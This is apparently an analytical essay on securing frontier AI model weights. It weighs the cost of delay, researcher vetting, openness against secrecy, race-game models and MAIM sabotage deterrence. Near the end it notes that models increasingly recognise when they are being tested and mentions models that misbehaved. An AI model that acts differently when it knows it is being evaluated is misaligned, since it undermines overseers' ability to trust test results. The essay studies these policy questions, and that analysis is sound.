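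The cost depends on when the owner does the security work. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so little money may be tied up while builders install shielding that was in the original plans. Shielding a data centre that is already running could mean closing it. At full capacity, a new 100-megawatt centre earns nearly $200 million a month, so closing it for one month could cost about as much as opening it three months late.

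A government could help companies recover some of the lost time. Thiergart has suggested rewarding companies that reach a high level of security with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Based on Carnegie's figures, the exemptions could easily be worth more than the cheaper power. If opening early gains as much as an equal delay loses, opening three months sooner is worth about $178 million, while a 25% cut in electricity prices is worth about $110 million.

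### What the experts disagreed about

The experts in RAND's 2026 study argued most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or company culture. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, people on both sides generally didn't deny that strong security was both necessary and expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost in a particular organisation.

ISL1 and ISL2 caused little argument. At the other extreme, ISL5 allows no exceptions to its rules, even for urgent repairs to a broken system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for model weights, because researchers share ideas all day in conversations and documents.

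Both groups of experts could be right, but about different secrets. A year of restrictions might be justified to protect a model that can automate AI research, but not to protect an idea that rivals will find in two months.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, thinks the strongest security would greatly slow AI development. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the policy change, he says he sees no plausible way to protect the company's model weights from state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting the use of its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He isn't a neutral judge, because he was defending a decision to drop what many people had read as a promise of such protection, but he knows much more than most outsiders about what the work would involve.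 If he is right, this protection would do more harm than the theft it prevents for a company trying to stay ahead of China, since even a one-year pause would be longer than the eight-month lead that CAISI measured this spring.

### How much delay is worth accepting?

Suppose a leader is eight months ahead, the chance of theft is 50%, and a theft would erase the whole lead. The expected lead is then four months. Strong security reduces the chance of theft to 10% but slows the leader. If the leader loses two months, the expected lead rises to 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 months. If the leader loses four months, the expected lead falls to 0.9 × 4, or 3.6 months, and the leader would have done better without strong security.

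In general, if *L* is the lead, *p* the chance of theft without the extra security and *q* the chance with it, security is worth having if it costs less than:

Break-even delay = *L* × (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

| Lead | Chance of theft without extra security | Chance of theft with it | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 50% | 10% | 3.6 months |
| 8 months | 50% | 30% | 2.3 months |
| 8 months | 20% | 10% | 0.9 months |
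| 8 months | 90% | 50% | 6.4 months |
| 4 months | 50% | 10% | 1.8 months |

A leader that considers theft almost certain can justify a long delay, even for security that fails half the time, while one that thinks theft unlikely should accept very little delay. Much of the disagreement about security may therefore come from different guesses about the chance of theft, and the public record does little to settle which guess is right.

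The example leaves out several things. A theft rarely erases a whole lead, because the thief still needs chips and the leader keeps improving its models. If a theft erased only half the lead, the break-even delay in the main example would fall from 3.6 months to 1.7. A company that slows down also loses ground to domestic competitors, who may not be paying for the same protection. On the other hand, an even chance of keeping an eight-month lead gives a longer average lead than a 90% chance of keeping a four-month one, but a government that mainly fears losing its lead altogether might prefer the second.

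The example also treats the delay as a one-time loss, but most of the friction lasts as long as the rules are in force. If security slows research by 10%, the accumulated delay reaches the break-even point of 3.6 months after about three years. At 20% it takes about 18 months, and at 50% about seven months. Brundage gives 50% as a hypothetical slowdown that no company could accept. He says most measures would slow research far less, but introducing all of them at once would be quite disruptive.

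### Foreign-born researchers

Vetting slows development in a different way, because it can shut out people a company can't replace. According to an estimate Sheehan gave Nikkei Asia, Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research. If progress fell in proportion, excluding all of them would set the United States back three to four months in the first year alone. In the main example, that delay would cancel most or all of the benefit of strong security. Some of them would also take their skills to competitors abroad. Brundage calls the downside of such measures "potentially infinite", because they could eliminate the advantage they are supposed to protect.

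Information about individual companies is poor. Thiergart said in 2025 that perhaps 70% of xAI's technical staff appeared to be East Asian, but she called her numbers informal, and they don't show how many of those staff were American citizens. She concluded that the United States should treat anyone who wants to work on its side and can pass suitable new checks as an asset.

Vetting people individually would exclude far fewer of them than a ban by nationality. Under the draft SL5 standard, the requirements depend on the job. Employees in the middle of its five tiers must report foreign contacts, those in the next tier up must also give notice of travel, and those in the highest must accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Nevo wants federal agencies to design a screening process that accounts for how quickly companies need to hire. This might require exceptions to employment law,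 and Nevo cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent.

Even careful screening misses some compromised researchers and rejects some honest ones. Suppose that 20 of a company's 2,000 researchers are compromised, and that screening catches half of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the others. The company would lose 99 honest researchers and still employ ten compromised ones.

The slowdown depends mostly on how many jobs need strict vetting. If only a few dozen people had access to the model weights, as some of RAND's experts wanted in 2024, a large company could probably fill those jobs with people who can get a government clearance, even if the process is slow. Protecting ideas in the same way would mean vetting most of the research staff. So a company that depends on foreign researchers has a strong reason to limit its strictest checks to the people who handle the weights.

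### Measures that cost little speed

Some measures barely affect researchers. Karnofsky calls Anthropic's limits on outgoing data "a pretty good bet", though he thinks there is room for debate. Researchers rarely need to send a terabyte out of a data centre, so most should never notice the limit. Companies can also reduce outgoing data by processing a model's output inside the enclave, for example by removing the intermediate reasoning and sending only the answer. Single sign-on, which lets staff reach many systems with one login, makes a company safer and saves time.

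Companies can share the cost of developing better security tools. Brundage suggests that governments and philanthropists pay for open-source software that lets employees use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. Each company would still have to adapt the software to its own systems, but wouldn't have to build it from scratch.

Even inexpensive measures take security staff's attention away from other security work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's emphasis on weights and outgoing data may have led the company to neglect many small, dull improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks.

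A company should judge each additional measure separately. If, in the main example, a basic programme delays development by half a month and reduces the chance of theft from 50% to 40%, the expected lead rises from 4 months to 4.5. A full programme that delays development by 3.5 months and reduces the chance to 10% gives an expected lead of 4.05 months, which is slightly better than doing nothing but worse than the basic programme alone. To be worth adding, the extra measures in the full programme would have to add less than 2.5 months of delay.

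### Building SL5 now and switching it on later

The SL5 Task Force and Nevo propose that companies prepare for SL5 early but impose the full rules only when a model becomes valuable enough. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, says the target is to make the switch in three to six months.

A company could save time by following the full rules for only the last six months of a two-year period. If the rules slow research by 20%, following them for the full two years would delay progress by 4.8 months, which is more than the break-even delay in the main example. Following them for only the last six months would delay it by 1.2 months. The company would be less well protected during the first 18 months, but a model stolen then would be out of date by the end.

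Preparing early is also the best answer to Karnofsky's objection. He describes a company that rushes to reach state-proof security and has to stop and wait for buildings and hardware that don't exist yet. If they already existed, the company would lose only the time needed to move its work and get used to the new rules. In the supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean expected the step from SL3 to SL5 to take about 12 months even with a top-priority government effort. Security professionals polled for the forecast also tended to think reaching SL5 would take more than six months. If preparation cuts Dean's 12 months to three, it saves nine months when they matter most in the race.

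Preparation also takes money and engineering time. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a company might never need them. Engineers who work on secure chips have less time to make chips faster. Nevo's small pilot centres are easier to justify, because the government could use them for sensitive work straight away. They could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out, after training, to need much more protection than expected.

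The largest uncertainty is how researchers would react when the rules came into force. Some might leave for a competitor, and others might find ways around restrictions that made their work impossible. A company could test this by having one team follow the full rules for a few months while a similar team worked as usual. This would give the company a rough measure of the slowdown and show which rules its researchers can't work under, while there was still time to change them.

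## When does openness serve a country better than secrecy?

A company that keeps its work secret slows other people's research as well as its own. Bostrom (2017) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others. It can publish its ideas, release its weights, disclose what its models can do, or share its safety methods and the problems it has found. Each gives a rival something different. Published weights give it a working model, while a published test score only shows how far behind it is. A country with good reasons to guard its weights may therefore have equally good reasons to be open about other things.

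### Publishing ideas

Any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Bostrom expects publishing to spread good techniques faster and save researchers from repeating one another's experiments. Wartime American patents fit this, since other inventors built less on the ones that stayed secret longest.

The traditional economic objection to openness is that a firm earns less from ideas it can't keep to itself, so it may invest less in finding them. Bostrom gives several reasons why firms would still invest. Copying takes time, so the inventor still has a head start. A mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore can profit from its own deposits even if other mines use the method. Firms also publish to attract able young researchers, who want to build a reputation. He concludes that progress would probably speed up if a single developer chose to publish more, but that a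 rule forcing everyone to publish could speed it up or slow it down.

Safety research may gain less than other research from general openness, because safety researchers already share much of their work. Outsiders could still be especially useful to it. A company soon finds out if its model can't write a program, but it can wrongly believe for a long time that the model is safe. Outsiders are more likely to notice the mistake.

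Faster progress for everyone doesn't necessarily help a country that wants to stay ahead. Bostrom notes that if all developers know the same methods, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data. At present that favours the United States. Suppose an American company has 30 times as much computing power as a Chinese rival, roughly the estimated difference between the training runs of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, and its methods are a year ahead. If methods improve threefold a year, its total advantage is 90 to 1. Publishing all its methods would reduce that to 30 to 1, still a large lead. If China had as many chips, the company's advantage would be only 3 to 1, and publishing would eliminate it.

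American companies also get ideas back from Chinese ones. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), DeepSeek's public reports explain how it saved computing by using only 37 billion of its model's 671 billion weights at a time and by storing numbers less precisely. A company can read such reports without publishing its own, but if every company did that, there would soon be no new reports to learn from.

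Bostrom suggests that a developer might publish early and stop later, because old ideas will have spread by the time AI becomes very dangerous, whether or not anyone published them. But a developer that can stop publishing at any time can't use openness as a convincing promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

### Giving away the weights

The leading Chinese developers have gone much further than publishing ideas by releasing the weights of models such as Kimi K3. They give up the chance to charge every user, but they gain programmers who build products on their models and write software that works well with them. If enough programmers do this, a company's methods can become the standard. Outside researchers can also test the models without asking permission, as the British and American governments did with Kimi K3 within about a week of its release.

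Amazon and Mistral also followed open-weight strategies in 2026. Amazon's motive may be close to that of Bostrom's mining company. It rents out computers and its own AI chips, so a customer who gets a model free may still pay Amazon to run it. For the same reason, income from an open model can go to another country. The American companies Google Cloud and Baseten run Kimi K3 for their customers.

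Foreign governments have a different reason to want open weights. Grogan argues that a government holding its own copy of a model doesn't depend on a supplier's policies or finances. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 shows the risk of that dependence. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a customer has already downloaded. Open models trailed the frontier by about four months on average in 2026, so Grogan exaggerates in claiming that they have caught up. But a ministry might reasonably prefer a slightly older model that it controls.

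How much a country loses by releasing a model's weights depends on which models are already openly available. A rival gains almost nothing from a model no better than the best existing open one, but if the leading company releases its newest model, the rival catches up at once and gets a copy whose safeguards it can remove. Open weights therefore suit a country that is behind better than one that is ahead, although the leader can still compete for users by releasing its older or smaller models.

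The leader can also compete on trust. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity can be America's secret weapon in the AI race*, an opinion piece by a former State Department chief of staff and a think-tank director, recommends that the United States promote its rules on disclosing software flaws and reporting incidents, which Chinese suppliers would struggle to match. By their figures, the United States accounts for about 40% of the world's cybersecurity spending and China for about 3%. They offer no evidence that foreign buyers choose AI models because of such rules, and a supplier that reports its failures may at first look worse than one that hides them.

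### A lead that leaves time for caution

The best-known recent case for secrecy is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to make its most powerful models safe, but not if a rival stole them. Bostrom had earlier given an example in which controlling an advanced AI takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer eight months ahead can do this work and keep its lead, but one four months ahead has to choose between the two. A developer whose model has just been stolen has no lead left to use. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a model slower or less capable.

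Later versions of the argument put more weight on AI that improves itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that such AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable one (cited in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). If he is right, the worst time to lose a model is in the months just before this self-improvement takes off.

A lead only helps if its owner uses it to be careful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but doubted that anybody could enforce it. Neither man offered to slow down alone. Amodei returned to the subject in a September essay, *We must pace the frontier* (cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). Secrecy makes it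 easier for a company to be careful, but one under commercial pressure may still prefer to keep its whole lead.

### Does it help to know how close the rival is?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a lead affects caution. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everybody. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams.

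Suppose that both teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The second team can win only by cutting its precautions to just below *s* − *Δ*, and winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore prefers to lose as long as the leader's precautions are no greater than:

*s* = *Δ* ÷ *e*

The argument for protecting a lead is that a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can take precautions of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. A theft that halved the lead would raise the chance of disaster to 80%.

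Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| Hostility (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
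| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but security can't produce that situation because a company can hardly hide its abilities from itself. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When each also knows the other's capability, even two strong teams take risks if they are closely matched. Hiding progress is therefore safer when skill matters a lot, while revealing it is safer when the teams are less hostile and cutting corners makes a big difference to who wins.

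In this model the better performer always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two countries' capabilities minus their precautions, the first country wins with probability:

*e*^(*mk*₁) ÷ (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not hostility. The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A country ahead by 0.5 wins 73% of the time if *m* is 2, and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 10. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains a country little, so both sides can be careful without hurting their chances much.

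Knowing a rival's capability then has two opposite effects. Countries that find they are far apart compete less, and countries that find they are close cut corners. In a simulation with very hostile countries, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. They illustrate the effects with four cases from history:

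| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Progress visible | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |
| Progress hidden | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons: low risk | Long-range missile race: high risk |

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed something similar. The United States built missiles quickly because it thought it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented much of this buildup. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 intensified the race by showing the Americans that a close rival had just overtaken them. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

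China's lag of several months looks more like the space race than the missile race. Whether publishing the size of the lag is dangerous depends on how decisive a few months are. If progress depends on lucky discoveries, a few months matter little, and accurate information prevents panic. But if AI starts to automate AI research and a small lead grows by itself, the same information could push both sides into dropping precautions. In either case, a country can reveal its progress while still protecting its model weights.

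### What theft does to the country behind

Only the winner's precautions matter in the basic versions of these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's precautions also affect the danger, for example because both countries test the technology. Countries then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. A stolen model could create this situation by giving the trailing country something dangerous to test.

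*Safety Not Guaranteed* looks at when a country uses a technology before it knows how to make it safe. If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the lagging one isn't very capable, the lagging country uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Theft is one of the quickest ways to catch up, so this result is another reason to guard the weights.

The evidence from people is less favourable to secrecy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round a player moved one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players behaved no more safely at 90% than at 60%, contrary to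 what the researchers had predicted. They made more unsafe moves when they were behind and after their opponent had made one, and tended to make fewer when ahead.

The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their main predictions failed, and the participants were students and office workers playing for small sums, so governments may behave differently. But the results suggest that a secure American lead could make America more careful and China less so. They also suggest that openness about safety practice could help, because a rival can only copy precautions it can see.

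### Seeing a rival stop

Two developers that both want to slow down face a related problem. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose profits grow as they improve their technology, while the risk of a disaster grows too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the yearly risk equals the yearly growth in profits from going further. If going further adds 8% a year to profits, they stop by the time the risk reaches 8% a year. (That may be acceptable to the firms but not to everyone else.)

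If firms are too slow to detect that a rival has stopped, they can end up racing forever because each expects the other to keep going. A firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival noticed and stopped too, so neither wants to go first, and disaster is eventually certain. Somewhat faster detection doesn't always help, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can make each one wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection solves this problem, but if trust is low enough, the firms race no matter how quickly they can detect a stop.

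An air-gapped data centre run by vetted staff would make a pause in AI training much harder to detect. Two countries that wanted to pause together would need another way to check, such as inspectors or devices that report how much computing a building does. These could reveal whether training had stopped while keeping the weights secret.

### Deterrence that depends on spying

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states should be able to see and sabotage each other's AI projects. They fear that the first country to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate all the others. They expect rivals to attack such a project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" that discouraged nuclear war.

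Under MAIM, each country spies on the other's most advanced AI projects. If one bids for dominance, for example by letting AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement, the other disrupts the project. The disruption might begin with a cyberattack that spoils a training run and, if that fails, escalate to threatening the data centre with missiles. A country that expects this has less reason to make the bid. The threat works only if the rival notices the bid in time and can disrupt it.

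Very strong security could stop both spying and milder sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles and would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to critics of MAIM, advise countries not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This advice conflicts with the aim of SL5, because a facility that keeps a leading intelligence service away from the weights will usually keep out its saboteurs too.

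Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that terrorists will get capable AI, so they have good reason to want weights protected from everyone except major states. Taken literally, that would mean security at about SL3. A foreign intelligence service could then see enough to be reassured, but could also steal the model. Arnold, who elsewhere calls for military-grade security, points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing the secrets behind it.

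Arnold doubts that either side could watch the other well enough even now. Spies can see chips and data centres but not a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials. A breakthrough might happen faster than spies could report it, and research is spread over many companies and sites. He worries about both missing a real breakthrough and attacking a harmless project. False alarms could easily be more common than missed breakthroughs. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of being close to a breakthrough in a given year, and spies would detect 90% of real cases but also raise the alarm in 10% of ordinary years. Only about a third of alarms would be real.

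Other critics focus on the threat itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence needs clearly communicated red lines that each side can monitor, and the ability and will to punish anyone who crosses them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the proposed red lines unclear and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the last stage before superintelligence.

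Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think deterrence can survive some vagueness, since nobody has published exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. They also cite projections that self-improving AI would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react. Their first point is persuasive, but it supports better monitoring and doesn't show that spying is good enough to rely on. They also want to add devices that verify where chips are and inspections of data centres. If such methods worked, countries could protect model weights well and still reassure each other. Arnold objects that the tools may not exist until it is too late.

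### Secrecy and public oversight

Secrecy also keeps information from a country's own citizens. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that many people fear giving a small group the power to create human-level AI and decide its values. Compartments make this worse, because a researcher at ISL5 who sees something alarming may not know what the rest of the project is doing or whom to ask. If the government runs the project, telling an outsider could be a crime.

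Publishing everything would spread power more widely, but Bostrom thinks it would also bring more developers close to the frontier and make it harder for any of them to pause. He prefers a mixture of openness and secrecy. He considers openness about safety methods clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and who controls it, since rivals who expect to benefit from the project's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. Disclosing what models can do helps society prepare but can also intensify the race.

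Companies already publish some safety information. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that issued or updated a safety framework in 2025, mostly voluntarily. A framework describes what a company plans to do, so the public also needs to know what happened, including failed tests, models that misbehaved and security breaches. Tests alone have become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested. Most reports of such problems would do little to help a rival build a better model.

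However, some safety information does reveal secrets, such as the evidence Anthropic withheld about AI speeding up its research. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI handled a similar problem by warning the public about weaknesses in cryptography without revealing their methods. Under this approach, the companies still decide what is too sensitive to publish.

An independent reviewer can check that decision by seeing the private evidence and publishing a conclusion, as METR has done at Anthropic. Each reviewer could leak, but a few add little risk. If each person has a 1% chance of being a spy, adding five reviewers to a group of 100 insiders raises the chance of at least one spy from 63% to 65%.
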